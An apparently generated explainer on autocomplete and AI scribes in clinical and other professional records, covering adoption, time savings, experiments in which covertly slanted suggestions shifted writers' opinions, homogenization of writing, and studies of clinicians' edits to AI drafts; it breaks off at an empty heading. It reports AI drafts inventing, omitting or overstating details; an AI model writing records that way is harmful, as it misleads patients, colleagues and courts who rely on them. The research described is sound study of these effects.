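# Autocomplete in Professional Records: How Suggested Text Changes Them and Who Is Accountable

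## How does suggested text get into a professional record?

A professional record is a note or report that a practitioner must keep and that other people rely on, such as a doctor's clinical note, a police report or a social worker's case note. The practitioner uses it to remember the case, and a colleague who takes over the case starts from it. Insurers use it to decide whether to pay claims, and courts and regulators may read it as evidence years later. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg, 2025) lists much the same purposes for occupational therapy, and notes that the progress note is the only kind of document that Ontario's regulator legally requires from therapists. Data-protection law in Britain and the European Union also gives the people described in records a right, with exceptions, to a copy of what organisations hold about them.

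All of these readers tend to assume that the person who signed the record chose its words. That assumption has become less safe since about 2023, because large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, now supply some of the wording. They may suggest a phrase while the practitioner types or write a whole draft for the practitioner to edit and sign.

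### Text that the author did not compose

Long before language models, practitioners signed words they had not written. The oldest device is the template. Gopinath, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Fast, Structured Clinical Documentation via Contextual Autocomplete*, describe emergency notes that open with a pre-filled line giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. They write that this works for routine cases but loses the subtleties of clinical reasoning. Many hospital systems also have "dotphrases", short codes that expand into stored text. Some clinicians copy notes forward, pasting yesterday's note into today's and updating what has changed. As a result, notes on one patient come to look much alike, and a statement can stay in the file after it has stopped being true. Leung, Coristine and Benis, in *AI Scribes in Health Care* (2025), attribute "note bloat", the growth of notes into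 long, repetitive documents, mostly to copying forward.

One advantage of templates and copied notes over generated text is that a person wrote them and anyone can inspect them in advance. A language model generates new text for each case, so nobody can read its output beforehand.

Autocomplete in hospital systems also predates the current models. A 2017 forerunner that Gopinath and colleagues cite ranked about 200 standard reasons for an emergency visit, and the hospital used it to record 99% of visit reasons. Their own system, which ran live at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, suggested conditions, symptoms, lab tests and medications as the doctor typed, and cut the keystrokes for these terms by 67%. It ranked conditions first by whether they appeared in the patient's past notes, then by their estimated relevance to the current visit, and broke ties by how common they were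 overall. A typical patient's past notes mentioned 65 distinct conditions, but doctors wrote an average of only five into the emergency note. The software's ranking can therefore affect which conditions doctors choose to record, and that choice is a good part of writing the note.

*MedKnowts* (2021), a prototype note editor, opened a similar menu when the clinician typed a slash. Users complained that the menu often left out the term they wanted and that it appeared when they didn't want a suggestion. *Human-machine interactions with clinical phrase prediction system* (Zaghir, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2024) analysed 183,098 selections by 1,763 users at Geneva University Hospitals, where doctors must enter patients' problems through a phrase-prediction tool. With practice, users changed what they typed to bring the right label to the top of the list, though the final label still came from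 a fixed vocabulary of 25,349 entries.

Language models extended autocomplete from terms to sentences. An inline suggestion is text that the model offers while a person types, which the person can accept, change or ignore. The clearest example from live records is an eye clinic in Freiburg, Germany, which Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) followed for a year in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*. When a junior doctor wrote the concluding section of a discharge letter, the system suggested up to a sentence or two in grey after the doctor's black text, using only information already in the patient's record. The doctor could press a key to accept the suggestion, word by word or all at once, or keep typing to dismiss it. The doctors who kept using the tool accepted 30.9% of suggestions on average, fully or in part, with individual rates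 ranging from almost none to all. Of the 27 doctors, 13 tried the tool and stopped using it, and three never switched it on.

Other tools draft the whole text before the practitioner starts writing it. Some summarise long files, and others draft replies to patients' messages. Epic's *AI for Clinicians*, a page by a large vendor of hospital record systems, reports that these drafts save nurses at the Mayo Clinic around 30 seconds per message. For the Ontario therapists, a model turned "scratch notes", the bullet points they jot down during a session, into a formatted progress note. The most important of these tools for professional records is the AI scribe, which records a conversation and drafts the record from it. It is usually called an ambient scribe in medicine and an AI transcription tool in social work. Similar tools can draft police reports from body-camera audio.

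### One consultation, from audio to sign-off

In an invented case, a 78-year-old woman sees her family doctor after a fall in her kitchen. She says, "I think I caught my foot on the mat, but I honestly don't remember going down." Her daughter is in the room, and an AI scribe is running on the doctor's phone.

Instructions about format, length and style influence the scribe's wording before anyone speaks. Some come from the vendor and some from the clinician or the clinic. In the observational study *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, all nine clinicians used prompts they had set up beforehand, and none modified them during the study. These clinicians therefore influenced the wording in advance, and in the same way for every patient.

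Next, speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript. Where a word is unclear, the software picks the most likely one. It may also label the speakers, and mislabeling them changes the content. If the daughter says "she's been dizzy for weeks" and the transcript attributes the line to the mother, the note will contain a symptom that the patient never reported.

The step from transcript to draft involves the most choices. *Aci-bench*, a dataset for testing automatic note-writing, describes a clinical note as having a set structure, clipped phrases, medical jargon that nobody spoke, and material from elsewhere in the patient's record. The model therefore has to select, reorder and translate what was said, and sometimes add information from the record. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a narrative review, separates scribes from ordinary dictation because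 dictation converts a clinician's deliberate speech into text, while a scribe also interprets the encounter and can therefore omit a detail, attribute it to the wrong person or make one up. In the invented case, "I honestly don't remember going down" might be quoted, left out, or changed to "denies loss of consciousness", which is a different claim.

Designers could have left this step to people. *PhenoPad*, a prototype from 2022, showed the transcript beside an editable note, and the clinician dragged across the passages worth keeping. This lets the clinician decide what to keep, but it also requires them to do the selecting, which is work that scribes are meant to remove.

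The clinician then edits the draft, and how much they change varies widely. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* reports a 2025 pilot among non-physician clinicians at an American health system, who kept 78% of the AI-generated content on average, with individuals ranging from 20% to 93%. The vendor calls this figure "effort reduction", but it equally measures how much of the model's wording survived the edit. The gap between this 78% and the 31% in Freiburg partly reflects different tools, tasks and ways of counting, but the designs also differ in that draft text stays in the note if the clinician does nothing, while an inline suggestion disappears.

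The last step is sign-off, when the practitioner adopts the text as their own record. Signing off carries legal duties that differ between professions. The final text usually looks to a later reader like any other note by that practitioner.

### Why a model has defaults

Given some context *c*, a language model estimates the probability p(*w* | *c*) that each possible word *w* comes next. The software picks a word, adds it to the context and repeats. A scribe's context includes the transcript and the instructions, while an inline tool's includes whatever the practitioner has typed so far.

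Suppose the draft for the woman in the kitchen has reached the words "Fall at home," and that three continuations are in play. The numbers are invented:

- "after tripping on a mat": 0.70
- "cause unclear": 0.20
- "possible loss of consciousness": 0.10

The first candidate ranks highest partly because of what she said and partly because most notes about a fall and a mat in the model's training text say that the patient tripped. Suppose a hundred patients describe their falls in exactly her words. If the software always picks the top candidate, all hundred notes will say that the patient tripped, even though the model gave other candidates a combined probability of 30%. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, about seventy will.

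Training on human preferences usually narrows the range further. After the first round of training, developers collect people's judgements about which of several outputs is better, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more probable. If the judges like clean, confident sentences, the three numbers might move to 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. Even with random drawing, about 92 notes in a hundred would then mention a trip. A model's default is the content, wording or degree of certainty it produces when nothing in the case or the instructions pushes it elsewhere.

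Instructions and further training can change a model's defaults. An instruction to keep the patient's own expressions of doubt would raise the second and third candidates. Further training on local documents moves the default towards local habits. The Freiburg team tuned its model on about 80,000 of the hospital's old discharge letters, and the Ontario centre tuned one on thousands of its therapists' past notes. Presumably such a model picks up a department's bad habits along with its good ones.

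Inline tools also let the practitioner steer the text by typing more of the sentence. If a doctor pauses after "Fall at home," the tool shows "after tripping on a mat" in grey, but if the doctor goes on to type "cause", that suggestion no longer fits and the model has to continue from the new word. A scribe doesn't allow this because it produces the whole sentence at once.

### Adoption, and the time it saves

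The fullest figures are for American doctors. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 72% of physicians used at least one AI tool in their practice. (The headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) Thirty per cent used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. Twenty-eight per cent used it for visit notes, charts or billing codes, and 19% for draft replies to patients. Doctors could name several uses, so the shares overlap. Doximity, an online network for doctors, found that 29% used voice-based documentation tools such as scribes in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November more than half of physicians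 in a new Doximity survey used AI daily, but that figure includes literature searches and all other uses, so it is weak evidence of how many use AI to write notes.

In Britain, 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care, and 98% of general practitioners have access to it through a single platform, Accurx, though this doesn't show how many use it. These figures come from Ada Lovelace Institute research, as summarised by CARE, a British charity. In continental Europe, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) covers notes from 1,295 clinicians, or roughly 180 each. One of the paper's listed affiliations is a scribe company.

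Organisations buy these tools mainly to save time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, is the largest study of whether they do. It covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received access to a scribe. The researchers compared the change in minutes each adopter spent in the record system after getting access with the change over the same months among colleagues without access. This removes the effects of stable differences between clinicians and of trends that affected everyone.

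Clinicians who adopted the scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time (about 10%) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall (about 3%). They saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Those who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation, but only 32% of adopters used it that much. Clinicians at four of the five sites had opted in, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the method cannot adjust for. The most solid estimates cover only about the first five months after adoption.

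These savings are far smaller than those in staged consultations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the encounter. The measures differ, and the JAMA figures count everyone with access, including people who barely used the tool. Real clinics also already had templates and dotphrases, and clinicians there may have spent some of the saved minutes on checking or on messages. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises another study that found the same modest saving but also longer notes, which leave the next reader more to get through.

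So time savings alone probably do not explain the enthusiasm. Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that they were unlikely to account fully for the falls in burnout that earlier studies had linked to scribes. Leung and colleagues point to clinicians' consistent reports that they feel more present with the patient when they are not typing.

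The Freiburg doctors who used inline suggestions also got faster, from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute, while the others went from 41.8 to 44.4. But that measure counts accepted words as written words, and the users had chosen the tool themselves. The trial, by Heilmeyer and colleagues, is unusual because it studied inline suggestions in live records. Nearly all the field evidence on real records concerns full drafts, mostly from scribes, while the evidence on inline suggestions comes mostly from laboratory writing tasks, including the experiments in which suggestions shifted the writers' own opinions. The trial measured typing speed and how often senior doctors sent letters back, but did not compare what the letters said.

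## Do writing suggestions change what people write and think?

Laboratory experiments can show whether suggestions change what people write, because researchers randomly assign who gets them and compare the texts. In most of these experiments, people recruited online write a short essay for a small fee while a model offers inline suggestions. None of the experiments used professional records. The researchers examine what position each text takes and how similar different people's texts are, and some also ask the writers afterwards what they think.

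### Opinions after writing with a biased autocomplete

The fullest test of whether suggestions change opinions is *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

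In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote unaided. A second group used an app like a word processor, in which GPT-3.5 suggested continuations of about 24 words that they could accept with the Tab key. The researchers had instructed the model to favour standardized testing. A third group had no autocomplete but first read a fixed list of the model's arguments. Everyone then filled in a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones, so that participants would not guess the purpose and adjust their answers.

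On a five-point scale, people who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote unaided. A group's average moves that far if almost half its members move one full step, such as from "not sure" to a mild yes. The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect, so reading the arguments accounts for only part of the shift, and seeing them mid-sentence while writing adds to it. About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted no suggested words, and their opinions shifted too.

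The other experiment measured how each person's views changed. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before the writing task, then had each person write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 made the suggestions, with a liberal or conservative slant depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant types "In my view" and the tool adds that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier views towards the slant of the suggestions, while the control group's views did not change.

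Roughly three-quarters of the participants who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers warned some participants of the bias before they started writing and debriefed others straight afterwards. They expected this to help because similar measures had worked against misinformation, but neither reduced the shift.

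Nobody knows for certain why the warnings failed. One possible reason is that the suggestions in these essays were mostly arguments, and learning that an assistant leans one way does not refute its arguments. With misinformation, people who hear that a claim is false know which claim to discard. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that several mechanisms are possible. People may adjust their stated attitude to match what they have just written, infer their attitude from it, or find that the one-sided arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. All of these could happen even if the writer knows about the bias, so a warning might not prevent them. The experiments could not distinguish between these mechanisms, and they measured only short-term effects.

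Describing the assistant differently may work better than a warning. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with inline suggestions from GPT-4o, in which people relied less on the AI when it was described as having values. But reliance on suggested text and change of opinion are different outcomes, as shown by the people who accepted no suggestions but whose opinions still shifted.

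### How the influence works

The 2026 experiments extend a study by some of the same researchers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had steered with a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

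GPT-3 tended to follow participants who argued firmly for one side, so the researchers tried to steer it by inserting a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. Even then, judges found that 86% of complete suggested sentences took the intended side, compared with 62% of suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun. A writer who types more before looking at a suggestion therefore has more influence on what it says.

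The judges labelled 9,223 sentences from the finished posts. Participants with the favourable model were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical model had an effect of the same size in the other direction. In the survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said that social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts had effect sizes (*d*) of 0.22 for the favourable model and 0.19 for the critical one, and researchers usually call values around 0.2 small. This measure is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread.

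Some participants pressed Tab to earn their $1.50 faster, and those who finished in under 160 seconds wrote the most slanted posts. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still wrote posts about half as slanted. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the model. One weakness of the study is that it asked people about their earlier opinions only after they had written, when the writing might already have influenced their answers. The four-topic experiment avoided this problem by surveying participants weeks in advance.

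Jakesch and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the model accepted more of its suggestions. This helps interpret the later result on participants who accepted none. Because those participants chose to accept none, comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups. But if people who opposed the model's view were more likely to refuse its text, the group probably contained more opponents than the control group did, and the true shift was, if anything, larger than it looked.

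In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write with a slanted assistant, then replayed each person's session and asked what they had been thinking at each step. The suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had settled on the next thought. One participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Participants then judged the suggested sentence, which they found easier than composing one.

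Most participants accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some if it merely did not contradict what they had planned to say. One participant had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants also felt in control because they could delete or change the text later.

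The team then analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When people saw suggestions on a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. So a suggestion can lead a writer to cover a topic even if none of its words end up in the final text. If that happens in a record, the text may show no sign of the influence.

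### Measuring how alike texts become

A model that offers everyone similar continuations may also make different people's texts more alike. This is called homogenization, and researchers usually measure it as mean pairwise similarity, the average similarity across all pairs of texts on the same subject (*n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for *n* texts).

The measure needs a rule for how similar two texts are. The simplest is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. In an invented example, three doctors each write a one-line note about a different patient. In one version, they write without suggestions. In the other, each types "Fell at home", accepts the suggestion "after tripping", and then adds the place.

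| Patient | Written alone | Written with the shared suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fell at home in kitchen, cause not clear | Fell at home after tripping, in kitchen |
| B | Fell at home on stairs, slipped in socks | Fell at home after tripping, on stairs |
| C | Fell at home overnight, found on bathroom floor | Fell at home after tripping, in bathroom |

Without the suggestion, notes A and B share four words ("fell", "at", "home" and "in") out of 12 different words, an overlap of 4/12, or 0.33. A and C share three of 13 (0.23), and B and C share four of 12 (0.33), so the mean overlap is 0.30. With the suggestion, A and B share five of nine (0.56), A and C share six of eight (0.75), and B and C share five of nine (0.56), so the mean rises to 0.62.

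The new notes omit the doubtful cause, the socks and the night on the floor, yet each looks acceptable on its own. The similarity score does not measure these omissions. If all three patients really had tripped, the same rise from 0.30 to 0.62 would be harmless, and a hospital that wants consistent notes might welcome it. The score is therefore of little use for judging records until someone compares the notes with what happened.

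The more often people accept suggestions, the more alike their notes become. If two authors each accept a suggestion with probability *a*, independently of each other, the share of pairs in which both accept it is *a*². At the Freiburg rate for inline suggestions, 0.31, that is about 10% of pairs. At the rate at which the American clinicians kept drafted text, 0.78, it is about 61%. The two rates are only roughly comparable, and the calculation assumes that the model offers both authors the same words, but it suggests that a model's default phrases will spread much further through full drafts than through inline suggestions.

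Most studies measure similarity with a method that, unlike word overlap, also recognises paraphrase. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and for ordinary prose a higher value means the texts are closer in content and style. Scores from different methods are not comparable, so only differences within a study are meaningful.

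### What experiments on homogenization found

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports an early controlled test. The researchers hired 38 experienced writers and collected 300 essays on ten topics, a third written alone, a third with GPT-3 and a third with InstructGPT. InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 mainly in that OpenAI tuned it on human feedback, which tends to narrow a model's range. Writers with a model pressed a key to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but did not have to accept any. Each model supplied about a third of the characters in the essays written with it.

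Padmakumar and He summarised each essay as a list of key points and used a word-overlap score to measure how similar the lists were. The score was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 for those written with GPT-3 and 0.166 for those written with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT score was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. They then separated the text people had typed from the text the model had supplied. The extra repetition was in the model's text, and the text people typed repeated phrases no more than the essays written alone did. The five continuations that InstructGPT offered at a time also resembled one another more than GPT-3's did (0.20 against 0.11).

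This is hard to reconcile with the reactive writers, whose essays changed even where they typed every word. The difference could be that Padmakumar and He used models with no instructed opinion and showed suggestions only on request, while in the *Reactive Writers* sessions the suggestions appeared unasked and all argued for one side. The disagreement matters for records because if all the influence comes through the accepted words, deleting or rewriting them removes it, but if some comes from where the suggestions direct the writer's attention, editing afterwards is too late to remove that part.

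Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied conditions closer to those in real tools, because they did not instruct their model to slant its suggestions. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States and randomly gave some of each group inline suggestions from GPT-4o, at most ten words long. Each participant wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

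The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested. Most of them kept typing until a suggestion fitted, but the Indian and American essays still became more alike, with mean cosine similarity rising from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them (*d* = 0.44). The suggestions shifted Indian participants' writing towards the Americans' unaided style more than they shifted the Americans' writing towards the Indians' unaided style.

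As another check, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country from the essay. It was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without suggestions and 83.5% for those written with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, when always guessing "India" would have scored about 55%. The emails don't mention dishes or festivals, so the differences that disappeared there were in style. Grammar correction doesn't explain the drop, since the tool reduced errors about equally in both groups.

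Some content also disappeared when people wrote with suggestions. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and celebrations lasting at least four days. An essay written with suggestions described lights, sweets, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Everything in that essay is true of Diwali, but also of many other festivals. This is perhaps the most useful example in the literature for record keepers, because someone checking only for errors would find none.

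The sample was small, though, and the statistics make the results look more certain than they are. The cross-country comparison counts 6,960 pairs of essays as separate observations, but they come from only 118 people. The classifier result is less statistically significant (*p* = 0.03) but safer to rely on.

### Chatbots, drafts and edits

Work published in 2026 examines kinds of help other than autocomplete. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) gave writers feedback through a chat window that inserted no text into the essay. Of 419 recruits, 247 passed the attention checks and wrote two usable essays. Some had no AI, some had one assistant, and some had two assistants built on different companies' models, with complementary roles such as raising counterarguments and checking the evidence. The mean similarity of ideas was 0.735 without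 AI, 0.748 with one assistant (*p* = 0.033) and 0.737 with two.

The increase with one assistant is small, and the difference between one and two assistants falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.065). The design also cannot separate the effect of the second model from the effect of dividing the roles. Both kinds of help improved the essays about equally, but people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

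How complete a suggestion is may matter more than the number of assistants. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people each wrote with and without an AI suggestion, and with it their texts moved towards the AI's on several measures. Nearly all of the effect came from an analytical task, in which the AI gave a full, direct answer. The effect was slight in a creative task, where the AI offered only a scaffold.

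A scribe's draft is a complete answer in this sense, and editing it does not restore the author's own style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) compared model-written drafts that people had edited with texts the same people wrote unaided. The edited drafts were less similar to one another than the raw drafts were, but much more similar than the unaided texts (an effect size of 1.42, on a scale similar to *d*). They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than the editor's own unaided writing.

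Language models can also change a text's meaning when asked to edit it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 student essays from 2021, along with experts' comments, to revise. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' were larger and all went the same way, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. The grammar-only revision removed "perhaps" and added a condition about efficient implementation that the student never stated. In a professional record, removing a "perhaps" can turn a suspicion into a finding.

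The same team had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with a chatbot available. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among heavy users of the chatbot. Participants chose how much to use it, so some of that difference may come from the people rather than the chatbot. For professional writing, the team studied peer reviews for a leading AI conference, 21% of which an earlier analysis had judged to be AI-written or heavily AI-edited. Scores in the AI reviews were a full point higher on average, and the reviews put less weight on clarity and significance. These differences may also come from the reviewers, since busy or lenient ones may be more likely to use a model.

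Overall, the claim of homogenization has support but is easy to overstate. The literature review in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes the controlled studies as giving the claim "partial support" and cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which style became more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same.

### From essays to records

The participants in these experiments wrote about opinions, often with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Practitioners record facts in a field they know and have a duty to be accurate, so it is unclear which of the findings apply to them.

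Suggestions should make the wording of professional records more alike, as they do with essays, because this effect hardly depends on psychology. If two doctors accept the same phrase, both notes contain it. The effect may be smaller than in essays, since templates and copied text already make notes alike. Changes measured in real notes are better evidence on this point than any essay study.

The leniency found in the interviews probably carries over as well. Expertise protects well against false suggestions, and a cardiologist will not accept the wrong drug. It protects less well against suggestions that are true but secondary. The Boston emergency doctors, for instance, left most of the conditions in a patient's past notes out of the new one, though presumably few of them were false. A doctor who checks only whether a suggestion is wrong would accept almost all of them, but the doctor needs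 to ask whether they belong in this note.

The size of the opinion shift in the experiments does not carry over to professional records. The experimental models were instructed to argue one side, the topics were open to reasonable disagreement, and the writers had no patient in front of them to contradict the text. A model's opinion will not change a blood pressure reading. Commercial documentation tools presumably have no hidden instruction to take sides, though Agarwal and colleagues found that a model without one still pushes in a consistent direction. But records also contain judgements, such as why someone fell or how risky it is to send them home. Practitioners often settle on these judgements while writing them down, and the essay writers' opinions also shifted as they wrote.

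Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, gathers evidence that training and experience often do not protect people from being swayed. German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before setting a sentence chose sentences closer to the number they rolled. A manipulated asking price swayed experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students', though the agents mostly denied it. Among 50 professional readers of mammograms, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. These cases involve numbers and images, not suggested sentences. Requarth notes that nobody has yet followed scientists using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts.

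Naaman, the senior researcher on the *Science Advances* paper, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. This may be only a partial safeguard. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. Those were quick judgements about ambiguous pictures, and a doctor who has examined a patient has more reason to keep their original judgement.

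Practitioners have stronger reasons to be careful than someone earning $1.50, but they often have less time, and the fastest writers in the 2023 experiment wrote the most slanted posts. The laboratory participants used a tool only once, whereas a practitioner may see thousands of its suggestions and might either learn to discount its tendencies or stop noticing them.

An experiment on practitioners could settle much of this. Several hundred doctors would watch the same filmed consultation, with an actor playing the woman who does not remember her fall in the kitchen. Each would then write the note under one of five randomly assigned conditions: unaided, with a tool's ordinary suggestions, with suggestions steered towards a trip, with suggestions steered towards a faint, or after reading a fixed list of the same points. The researchers would check which facts from the film each note contains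 and how firmly it states the cause. They would also ask the doctors, right after writing and again a week later, how likely a faint was and whether they would order a heart tracing.

Nobody knows the true cause of the fall, so the experiment would compare two steered groups. Any difference between them must come from the suggestions, whichever reading is correct. The group with ordinary suggestions would show how much of that difference arises with an unsteered tool. Asking doctors for their estimate before they write would make the measurement more precise, but it might commit them to an answer, which is why Jakesch and colleagues avoided it. The experiment could ask only half the doctors for an early estimate.

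The obstacle is recruiting enough doctors. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups reliably takes about 16/*d*² people in each. Detecting an effect as small as the 2023 opinion shift (*d* of about 0.2) would take 400 doctors per group, or 2,000 in all, while an effect of 0.5 would take 64 per group. Fewer doctors would be needed if each wrote notes on several filmed cases.

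## What do AI drafts change in clinical notes?

When a clinic uses an AI scribe, its record system can keep both the model's draft and the note the clinician signed. Comparing the two shows what clinicians do with a model's wording in real patients' notes that carry legal weight, which the essay experiments could not show. The largest comparisons come from the University of California, Irvine, whose outpatient clinics began piloting two commercial scribes in late 2023. These comparisons cover only full drafts, and nobody seems to have published a similar one for inline suggestions.

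### What clinicians edit

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties for *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* They split the edits into 713 units, each a sentence or a few sentences around a change. Eight coders labelled what had changed, and a unit could have several labels. Edits involved tests, procedures and orders in 40.0% of units, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 4.1% of units had changes to how certain a statement sounded.

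Some edits fixed apparent mistakes, such as changing "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. Others added information the scribe could not have heard, as when hand surgeons replaced general descriptions with measurements for each finger. Doctors in an Australian hospital trial explained that much of what belongs in a note is never said aloud, or is said only in simplified form for the patient (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*).

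The Irvine coders had no recordings of the visits, so they could not tell whether an edit corrected an error, followed a doctor's habit or introduced a new mistake. The same limit applies to all the Irvine studies.

### Hedging

Clinicians made few edits to how certain a statement sounded, but some of those edits changed the medical meaning. They replaced "due to" with "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" with "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease". One draft gave a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles, and the clinician changed it to a suspected drug reaction, consistent with a negative test result.

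Hedging is wording that marks uncertainty, such as "likely" or "cannot rule out". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies hedging in 62,811 pairs of drafted and signed note sections. The study's software matched similar sentences in the draft and the signed note. Where two matched sentences differed, it treated the sentence as rewritten and searched the old and new wording for 536 hedging terms. The table sorts the sections by whether the rewritten passages contained any of these terms.

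| | Hedging after editing | No hedging after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging before editing | 1,953 | 3,135 |
| No hedging before editing | 4,803 | 52,920 |

The sections on the diagonal, 1,953 and 52,920, had the same status before and after, so they say nothing about which way clinicians tend to edit. The other 7,938 sections changed. If clinicians had no tendency either way, about half of these would have gained hedging and half would have lost it. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, measures how far the two counts are from equal:

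(4,803 − 3,135)² / (4,803 + 3,135) ≈ 350

Clinicians added hedging more often than they removed it, a difference Zhou and colleagues report only as *p* < 0.001.

Most of the extra hedging in the passages that clinicians rewrote came with extra words, so it doesn't show that the AI drafts were too certain. The rewritten passages grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, while the rate of hedging terms barely changed, from about 2.9 per hundred words before editing to 3.0 after. The rate was 3.1 in sentences that clinicians typed from scratch.

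The individual substitutions are better evidence that some drafts were overconfident. The most common, with 71 cases, replaced "likely" with "possibly", and the reverse was not in the top ten. However, eight of the top ten involved "or" or "if", which often don't express doubt. Clinicians may also hedge for reasons other than doubt. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said that phrases such as "low suspicion" can protect them legally.

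Doctors' edits made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. Dermatologists moved furthest towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists and urologists on average moved towards certainty, so no single default would suit all of these doctors. Drafts from one of the two vendors needed a larger correction than drafts from the other, though the vendors may have served different kinds of clinic.

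The test also leaves out most of the note. It doesn't compare the 216,199 sentences that clinicians deleted with the 165,939 they inserted, and it doesn't cover the sentences they left alone, where the signed note keeps the model's default degree of certainty. If the draft for the woman who fell in her kitchen reads "fall after tripping on a mat" and the doctor leaves it, the note looks the same whether the doctor agreed with the wording or never noticed it. These data can't show how often signers notice such wording.

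### Words that judge the patient

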